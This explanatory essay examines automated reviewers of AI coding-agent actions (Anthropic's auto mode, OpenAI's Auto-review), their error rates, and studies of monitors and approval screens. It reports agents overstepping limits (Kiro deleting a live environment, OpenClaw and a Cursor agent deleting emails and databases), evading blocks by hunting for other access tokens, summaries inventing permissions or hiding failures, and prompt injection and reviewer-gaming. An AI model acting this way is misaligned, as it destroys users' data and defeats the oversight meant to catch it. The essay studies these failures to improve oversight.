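1. Tools that can't change anything, such as those for reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions covered by the user's narrower allow-rules.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run without review, because the developer can inspect them later through version control.
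3. Everything else goes to a classifier, a language model that decides whether to block the action. This includes shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.
4. The classifier first acts as a fast filter. It answers only yes or no, under an instruction to block when in doubt. If it doesn't flag the action, the action runs.
5. If it does flag the action, the classifier considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
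6. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach, not a way round the block.
7. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code turns to the user. If it is running without a screen, it stops instead.

The classifier has a list of more than 20 kinds of action to block, such as destroying data irreversibly, switching off logging or running code from an untrusted source. It also checks whether any of a short list of exceptions applies and whether the user authorised the action. Its instructions define authorisation narrowly. "Clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question, not as authorisation.

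The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. Instructions planted in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly. A separate program scans incoming material for such instructions and warns the agent about them. But without tool results, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found a job number in a list or made it up. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing facts, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work.

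OpenAI's Auto-review covers only requests to go outside the sandbox. OpenAI says these include blocked network requests and edits to files outside the workspace. The user still decides whether Codex may operate other applications on the computer.

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After 4 of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. So the user had to answer 3 requests instead of 720.

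Auto mode doesn't review edits inside the project, while Auto-review doesn't review actions that Codex can take inside the sandbox.

### How often automated review is wrong

Anthropic published these error rates for auto mode in March 2026:

| Test | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions blocked (10,000, from Anthropic's staff) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overeager actions missed (52) | 6.6% | 17% |
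| Artificial attempts to leak data missed (1,000) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removes nearly all false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. Calculated from the first two rows, d′ rises from about 2.9 to 3.6 and c from about −0.1 to 0.8. The reasoning stage therefore makes the classifier better at telling the two kinds of action apart and more likely to approve. These values are rough because the ordinary and overeager actions came from different collections. With only 52 overeager actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 percent.

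The low rate of false alarms is an advantage. If 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, a reviewer with these error rates would block about 8 of them, along with 4 legitimate ones. The calm human reviewer in the earlier example also blocked 8 harmful requests, but blocked 198 legitimate ones too.

OpenAI's figures look similar. Auto-review denied 90.3 percent of artificial overeager actions and 99.3 percent of artificial prompt injections, and approved 99.1 percent of real requests to leave the sandbox. Each company wrote its own tests, so the numbers can't show which system is better.

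Outside researchers got much worse results with harder cases. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave Claude Code 128 tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, extent or risk was not. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81 percent of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Part of the reason is that 93 of the 253 actions never reached the classifier, because they were edits inside the project. For example, when the usual cleanup command was unavailable, the agent often edited the underlying files instead. But even among the other 160, the classifier missed 70.3 percent of the unauthorised actions and blocked 31.9 percent of the legitimate ones. That gives a d′ of about −0.06, which means it couldn't tell the two kinds of action apart at all.

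Ji and colleagues deliberately chose ambiguous tasks and tested an early version, and they say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent. Still, the result suggests that a single error rate for automated review means little unless we know how clearly users express themselves.

Anthropic has improved the classifier since then. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic used the successful ones to strengthen auto mode. The overall miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2 percent of those it had caught. Anthropic cautions that these attacks are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7 percent isn't an estimate of the miss rate in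 ordinary use.

### When the command doesn't show what it will do

A more basic problem is that a classifier, like the developer who approves `npm test`, may read a command correctly and still fail to identify what it does.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 tasks in which a harmless-looking request leads the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a safe twin with the same request and the same command but a harmless tool. Auto mode blocked few commands in either group, and 62.7 percent of the dangerous tasks ended in harm. (Wu and colleagues used an OpenAI model as the classifier and a Chinese model as the agent, so they tested auto mode's design more than the product Anthropic ships.)

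When Wu and colleagues' own reviewing model could see only the conversation, its stricter review prevented more harm but also blocked 61.8 percent of the safe twins.

They then ran each command in a sealed copy of the workspace and gave the reviewing model a short report of what had changed. In one case, a user asked for a routine database migration, but the command also dropped three tables, so the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes. The system kept the changes if the reviewing model approved them and otherwise restored the earlier state. When this method replaced auto mode's classifier inside Claude Code, harm fell from 62.7 to 6.9 percent and the share of safe twins blocked fell from 3.9 to 2 percent.

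A trial run is a promising remedy because it supplies evidence instead of requiring more caution. But nobody can take back a sent email, so the trial has to run without a real network connection. Hostile code might also do nothing harmful during the trial and cause damage later.

Simon Willison had raised a similar worry in March, when auto mode first appeared. Willison (2026) pointed out that its default exceptions let an agent install the software packages a project lists, so auto mode wouldn't help if an attacker had corrupted one of them. This had happened to a popular package the morning he wrote. In August he imagined a package with instructions for the agent to fetch a second, malicious package before running the tests, and he wasn't sure how any version of auto mode could protect against that.

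He would rather run agents in a sandbox that keeps them from reaching anything harmful and whose limits don't depend on a model's judgement. Anthropic's answer is in effect that sandboxes take a lot of upkeep, because each new capability needs configuring, and that anything that needs the network weakens the isolation. Both points seem right, and a company can use a sandbox and a classifier together, as OpenAI does.

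### Harm in flagged sessions

In the real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 2.4 percent of those using auto mode contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 6.3 percent of those using manual approval. "Serious" means at least 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is irreversible harm to a whole company. Auto mode also did better at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

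Besides users' choice of mode, this comparison has another selection problem, because the percentages are of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose serious harm occurs in 63 of 10,000 manual sessions and 63 of 10,000 automated ones, and the safety systems flag all of these harmful sessions. If they flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, 6.3 percent of the flagged ones contain harm. If they flag 2,625 automated sessions, perhaps because they also react to dangerous attempts that the classifier blocked, the figure is 2.4 percent. Auto mode would then look safer even though both modes were equally harmful.

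Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode, so the figures can't rule this out. The opposite bias is possible too.

### Removing the person

Wang and colleagues argue that people have to stay involved in an agent's security decisions, for five reasons:

- Requests are imprecise. "Fix this bug" is a poor standard for judging borderline actions.
- Some of what matters is only in the user's head, and a better model can't recover information that nobody gave it.
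- An attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the reviewing model in the same way.
- A rule or an approval expresses what the user wants directly, while a model has to infer it.
- In April 2026, all 21 of the products they examined kept a person involved.

The evidence from products quickly became outdated. Anthropic began making auto mode the default for individual and team plans on 14 August, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists it as the normal starting mode on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. These changes show what Anthropic trusts and what its customers will accept, the same kind of evidence Wang and colleagues relied on.

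Hiding tool results from the classifier partly addresses the worry about attackers. Anthropic also commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test auto mode, and none of its 720 prompt injection attempts against three Claude models succeeded. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09 percent even in bypass mode, which has no classifier, so the test mainly shows that the models resisted these attacks by themselves. Within two weeks of auto mode becoming the default, Willison (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had found an attack that got past auto mode most of the time.

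Direct expression is more reliable when the user has thought about it. A rule that an agent may read only one folder is exact, and a program can enforce it, but a "Yes" pressed by reflex is weak evidence of what the user wants. In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands, while auto mode blocked 89 percent. The classifier can therefore be better than the user at detecting danger, even though it has less information about the user.

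The argument from missing information holds up best, and Anthropic's analysis supports it. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly decided that the user had consented. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to shared code), the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic tried changing the classifier's instructions but found no fix that did more good than harm. The tasks on which d′ fell to zero in Ji and colleagues' study were ambiguous in the same way.

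Anthropic's experiment can't settle the question, because its commands were dangerous whatever the user wanted, and the testers had little private knowledge to contribute in somebody else's environment. A fairer test of Wang and colleagues' view would use people's own projects and ambiguous requests they wrote themselves. People might do much better than the classifier there, or they might approve by reflex, as they usually do.

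Wang and colleagues don't want more prompts either. They propose that models handle the clear cases and help people express their intentions, for example by finding the ambiguities in a request before work starts. Users would then answer questions while they are still thinking about what they want, which seems a better use of their knowledge than having them approve one command after another.

They also object to invisibility itself, because users who can't perceive a safeguard can't judge how far to trust it or work out why it blocked something legitimate. Auto mode is partly visible, since it gives a reason when it blocks an action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) quotes an engineer at Gusto who said that when it stopped him, "it made sense and explained why". But a Codex customer who found that Auto-review accounted for a large share of a month's usage asked on OpenAI's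 forum what triggers it, what it does and how to turn it off (*What triggers codex-auto-review, why is its usage so high*). This is only one person's complaint, but the confusion is much like that of the Windows users who didn't know what their computers were doing.

Anthropic accepts that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who really does check every action, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The engineer at Gusto, for example, leaves auto mode when he works on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, does the same before Claude's comments on a colleague's code go out. A manager at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people.

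These customers appear in Anthropic's marketing, so they may be unusually careful. Their method also requires the user to notice that the work has become dangerous before the agent acts, and a user who has seen no prompts for hours may not notice in time.

### Who oversees the reviewer?

The rule that brings the user back after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session provides human oversight of the agent, not the classifier. A classifier that wrongly approved everything would never block anything, so the rule would never bring the user back.

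The rule isn't much of a check on false alarms either. If the classifier blocks 0.4 percent of ordinary actions, a session would need about 5,000 of them on average to reach 20 blocks. The rule only partly limits an agent that keeps trying. Suppose an agent attempts the same harm in three ways and the classifier has a 17 percent chance of missing each attempt. If the misses are independent, the probability that at least one attempt gets through is 1 − 0.83³, or about 43 percent.

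Users could find the classifier's mistakes by reading the record of what the agent did, but that brings back the work that auto mode was meant to save. An employer is better placed to find them because it can use telemetry to look for patterns across many sessions. Garner Health's manager said that letting all employees build their own workflows without telemetry would be "very dangerous". Even with telemetry, somebody still has to recognise a harmful action in the data.

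Most of the oversight therefore falls to the companies that make the classifiers. Trębacz and colleagues write that OpenAI tracks how often Auto-review approves and rejects requests and how often users override it, and that it watches for attempts by Codex to game the reviewer. They warn that testers have misled Auto-review into approving commands, and that it offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that the company also publishes the policy the reviewing agent follows. Outsiders can therefore examine the rules, but they can't tell from them how often the agent misapplies them.

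Measuring a classifier's accuracy requires testing it on actions whose correct answer is already known, as Ji and colleagues and Wu and colleagues did. Classifiers are easier to test this way than people, because a tester can give a classifier the same thousand commands after every update without fatigue or memory of the last test affecting the results. But every session that uses the classifier shares its weaknesses, so an attacker who finds one can keep exploiting it until the company notices and fixes it.

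## When the agent itself writes the request

An agent chooses which of its actions come up for review, whether the reviewer is a person or a model. In most login ceremonies, by contrast, the website's designers decide in advance to ask everybody for the same thing, such as a password, so somebody trying to get in can vary only the answer.

With an approval prompt, the agent picks the action and often writes the description next to it. If the user refuses, the agent can propose something else. Websites limit the number of wrong passwords, and the server can check the tenth guess as easily as the first because the right answer stays the same. An agent's second attempt, however, may look nothing like its first. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other access tokens without asking. A user who would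 never give the agent a new password might not realise that a command to search some files serves the same purpose.

An agent can also end up in a role that the designers meant for a person. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from December 2025 in which Amazon assigned its programming agent Kiro to fix a bug. Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, so it could change live systems without asking for the two-person sign-off normally required. It decided to delete and recreate the environment, and a cloud service in mainland China went down for about 13 hours.

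### How this differs from phishing

In phishing, too, the attacker wants a particular answer and chooses the wording, layout and timing of what the person sees. An agent following an attacker's instructions can do the same, and Hossain and colleagues cite research finding that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them.

But many defences against phishing check where a message or login comes from. A browser compares a page's address with a list of known fakes, and number matching ties a login to the screen in front of the user. An approval prompt would pass any such check even if the requested action were wrong, because the prompt comes from the real program and concerns a real action by an agent that the user started.

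Unlike a phishing page, an agent's request also has no single safe response, because someone who refuses everything their agent proposes loses the benefit of having one.

Phishing also requires someone who intends to deceive, whereas an agent can mislead the user by mistake. If it mistakes a shared resource for a test copy, it will describe the deletion as harmless, without the false urgency or odd spelling that might give away a phishing message. Prompt injection is closer to phishing, but the attacker's request reaches the user through the agent, in the words of a program that has probably been right until then.

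### The deleted inbox

The inbox incident that Yan cites happened in February 2026 to Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta. She had told an agent called OpenClaw to "confirm before acting". Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*, reports that she first tried the agent on a small test inbox and then let it work on her real one, where it began deleting messages. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. By the time she ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails, according to Wang, Zhu and colleagues.

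Yue called this a "rookie mistake", but it is easy to make because her instruction reads just like an ask rule. Claude Code enforces an ask rule, whereas Yue's instruction was only text for the model to read, and nothing outside the model blocked its actions until she answered. In Bella's terms, the instruction looked like a compliance-forcing design for the agent but was free choice. Michael and Roesner put systems like this in a category that relies on "best-effort compliance from the agent".

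If the size of the real inbox caused the problem, as Ahmed's account suggests, the small test couldn't have revealed it. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task many agents replace most of the earlier history with their own summary, a process called compaction. If the summary leaves out an instruction, the agent continues without it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) cites a study in which agents took prohibited actions after compaction had dropped a safety rule.

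An enforced prompt would have stopped the first deletion. It might not have saved the whole inbox, since a user who has to answer 200 prompts about old emails may well approve most of them. But Yue would have had time to notice what the agent was doing.

### What 695 incidents add

Wang, Zhu and colleagues searched 3,754 records in two public databases of AI incidents and kept 695 in which the failure arose between an agent and the people using or encountering it. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one. They also recorded how much the agent did by itself. In the 242 high-autonomy incidents, the agent led the work and the person only delegated it, approved proposals or observed.

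The table shows the kinds most relevant to approving and stopping an agent.

| Kind of failure | Incidents | High-autonomy incidents |
|---|---|---|
| The agent went beyond what the user thought they had delegated | 261 | 91 |
| Nobody noticed an error before it had further effects | 152 | 38 |
| The user couldn't easily pause, redirect or limit the agent | 81 | 36 |
| The failure was visible, but too late to stop it | 60 | 54 |
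| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody could undo or properly correct the result | 42 | 20 |

The incident with Yue's inbox is one of the 42 failed attempts to stop an agent or hand control to a person. In another case, a journalist asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. A Cursor agent deleted a company's production database and all its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for anyone to interrupt.

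High-autonomy incidents make up 35 percent of the collection but 90 percent of the cases where people saw the failure too late, as one would expect when an agent completes many steps between human checks. However, the databases contain what journalists and others chose to report, so Wang, Zhu and colleagues don't treat the counts as measures of how common each failure is. Their definition of an agent is also broad enough to include companion chatbots and Tesla's Autopilot. Their search seems to have missed about 230 cases, since 23 of 280 randomly sampled records that it had left out belonged in the collection. All 23 fitted the existing 12 categories, so the categories seem more reliable than the counts.

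Their most useful observation for approval prompts is that a checkpoint can fail in several ways. An agent may skip it or inherit the authority of the person who was supposed to approve. The checkpoint may be missing for the one action that matters, or people may approve everything out of habit. In all but the last case, the reviewer may never be asked. Only habitual approval is a failure by the reviewer, which is the kind Bella's designs are meant to deal with.

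### When each step is allowed but the result is forbidden

Even a checkpoint that works may ask the person about too small a part of the task. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile some supplier invoices and send an outside auditor the summary totals only:

1. The agent reads the invoices, along with a supplier's note in which somebody has planted instructions.
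2. Following those instructions, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`.
3. It asks the user for permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

The agent is allowed to send email, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. A careful person could check all of this and still approve what they had forbidden. Under a standing rule that allows emails to the auditor, the agent would send the file without asking for approval.

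Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. In a local violation, such as sending money to a prohibited recipient, a reviewer can see the problem in the request itself. The distinction matters less for a typical login, where the designers fix the sequence of steps in advance. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody has examined the sequence before the request appears.

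To catch cumulative violations, Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records each tool call and its effects, and keeps track of where every file came from. When the agent creates a file from several inputs, the new file inherits the history of all of them:

history(new file) ⊇ history(input 1) ∪ … ∪ history(input k)

The symbol ⊇ means that the new file's history contains at least everything on the right. `report.csv` therefore keeps its connection to the raw invoices even if the agent copies and renames it. To be cautious, the rule includes files the agent read even if it used nothing from them.

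This history alone can't settle the question, because a legitimate file of totals also comes from the raw invoices. The monitor has to check how the agent produced the file and compare that with the user's instruction. It then classifies the request as allowed, a violation, or unknown if the record has gaps.

### The four screens

The last of the four interfaces in Hossain and colleagues' experiment is organised by consequence and builds on this kind of record. It quotes the user's original instruction and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. Above the buttons, it states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that the agent would send it to the auditor. The user can open the events that support this statement. The screen doesn't label the action a violation, so the user still has to compare the statement with the instruction.

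The chronological log contained the same facts, so comparing the two screens tests whether organising the facts helps, separately from whether having them helps.

Across the 960 decisions, unsafe approvals fell from 55 percent with the conventional prompt to 24 percent with the consequence screen, and d′ rose from 1.26 to 1.77. Most of the improvement came from having the facts at all. Each group decided on 120 harmful requests. Compared with the conventional prompt group, the log group approved 27 fewer of them and the consequence screen group approved 37 fewer.

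The extra benefit of organising the facts is uncertain for both d′ and unsafe approvals. The rise in d′ from the log to the consequence screen was 0.17, with a standard error of about 0.27. That standard error treats every decision as independent, so it understates the uncertainty. The total rise from the conventional prompt was about 0.5, a little less than two standard errors. There is therefore fairly good evidence that the fuller screens reduced unsafe approvals, but weaker evidence that people were judging better and not just refusing more often.

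Other measurements support the idea that people understood more:

| Screen | Comprehension questions answered correctly | Median time per decision | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 57.1% | 16.3 s | 27.3 |
| With exact details | 67.9% | 23.4 s | 31.6 |
| With instructions and log | 76.7% | 38.6 s | 44.3 |
| Organised by consequence | 81.7% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

People's confidence also matched their accuracy best with the consequence screen. This is encouraging, because the clearer display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested seemed to make people more confident in wrong answers. That display marked requirements as met with green ticks, whereas the consequence screen left users to judge for themselves. This may explain the difference, but the tasks also differed.

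The drawback is that, at the median speeds in the table, a hundred decisions a day would take 55 minutes with the consequence screen and 27 with the conventional prompt. A developer is unlikely to accept the extra time for every command, so the screen makes most sense for a few serious actions.

The consequence screen also didn't help with every kind of violation. When recognising the danger required following a dependency across several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with the log and the same number with the consequence screen. Hossain and colleagues suspect that a single sentence is too short to explain a chain of several files, and suggest a diagram or a step-by-step account. The numbers are too small to conclude more. The volunteers were unpaid and recruited through social media, and the researchers had not registered their analysis in advance.

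### Who should keep the record

In the experiment, every statement on the consequence screen was correct. A real monitor will sometimes miss a violation, and the user may then see a reassuring screen. Hossain and colleagues tested their monitor separately on 120 prepared violations. It flagged 107, missed 7 and classified 6 as unknown. It caught 86 percent of the cumulative violations. That fell to 64 percent when part of the record was missing, and to 20 percent when the monitor no longer kept track of earlier steps.

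The monitor records the agent's actual tool calls and ignores what the agent says about them. In the invoice case, an agent following the planted instructions could describe the attachment as the summary the auditor was waiting for. If the screen repeated that description, the user would have more to read but no better evidence. (Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations from auto mode's classifier for much the same reason.)

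An agent's account can also be wrong when there is no attacker. Chu examined summaries that two small open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, wrote when their histories grew too long. Chu checked these against a separate list of what the agent was allowed to do in each simulated task. In one set of new tasks, 0.1 percent of Qwen's summaries and 1.3 percent of gpt-oss's included a permission that the agent didn't have.

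For example, a person called Ben Mehta approved a name change and withdrew his approval two steps later. The summary still recorded a conditional approval from him. Chu restarted the agent from this summary four times, and the agent made the change in two of the runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the agent did not make the change in any run.

Across 120 such runs, replacing the false permissions reduced unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. Chu chose this analysis after seeing the data, and in a later set the reduction was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48 runs. The share of false permissions is also uncertain, because it relies on AI readers that looked only at summaries flagged by a simple program.

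An agent can write many summaries during a long task, so an error rate of 1.3 percent per summary adds up. If it writes ten and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false permission is 1 − 0.987¹⁰, or about 12 percent. Larger models may do better, but the problem isn't confined to small ones. Chu reports that OpenAI found instructions to hide failures or invent missing data in 2.15 percent of one model's summaries during training and 0.27 percent of another's. OpenAI says it lowered the rate in later training.

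Asking the agent to explain itself isn't a reliable substitute for a record either. When Claude created an email draft without asking under the "Needs approval" setting, Michael and Roesner asked it why, and it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. That may be true, but the evidence of how the program had handled the action was in the browser's log. Even an accurate record of the request doesn't guarantee safety, because the program can execute a different action from the one the user approved.

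### Is a fifth design needed?

The consequence screen is a free-choice design for the user, who can press either button without reading anything. It isn't invisible, and it probably isn't beautiful either, since its workload score was 43, compared with 27 for the conventional prompt.

But "free choice" is a poor description of Hossain and colleagues' screen, because Bella uses the term for designs that ignore the human factor, such as SSH's fingerprint question, which gives the user nothing to compare the fingerprint with. Hossain and colleagues designed their screen around what people need in order to decide. The typology has no name for this, although Bella ends the 2020 article by conjecturing that there may be further approaches.

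One could call the missing category informative design. In this kind of ceremony, the person still makes the decision but receives the evidence needed to judge the case from a source other than the party under review. Without the requirement for a separate source, a ceremony in which the agent wrote a long and persuasive justification for each request would count as informative.

The boundary of the informative category is somewhat unclear, because every prompt informs people to some extent and the designs overlap. Having to retype a software publisher's name, for example, is compliance-forcing, but it also draws attention to the evidence. We can still test whether an informative design works, because it should raise d′, as retyping did and the ten-second wait did not. The log and the consequence screen pass this test only provisionally, because the estimates are uncertain.

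Informative design is also less ambitious than Bella's three remedies, which are meant to work however people behave. People who saw the consequence screen still approved about a quarter of the harmful requests. Informative design is meant to improve a person's judgement, but safety still depends on that judgement, so the design is useful only for judgement steps.

It isn't always the best choice for a judgement step either. Hossain and colleagues also let their monitor block actions without asking anyone. The number of attacks that led to an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 of 120 with one agent, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each agent completed only 4 fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Both agents used small models far weaker than current ones, so the number of successful attacks is a poor guide to how today's products would perform. But the result suggests that a monitor may not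 need a person's help when the record is complete and the user's instruction is clear.

Hossain and colleagues would therefore let the monitor decide the clear cases and send the unknown ones to the user, with a note of what evidence is missing. This seems sensible, but their experiment with volunteers didn't test it. The volunteers saw complete and correct evidence, while users in this arrangement would see mostly incomplete evidence. Those users might look for the missing evidence, refuse out of caution or approve as usual. Hossain and colleagues say the next study should give people wrong or incomplete summaries and measure whether they notice.
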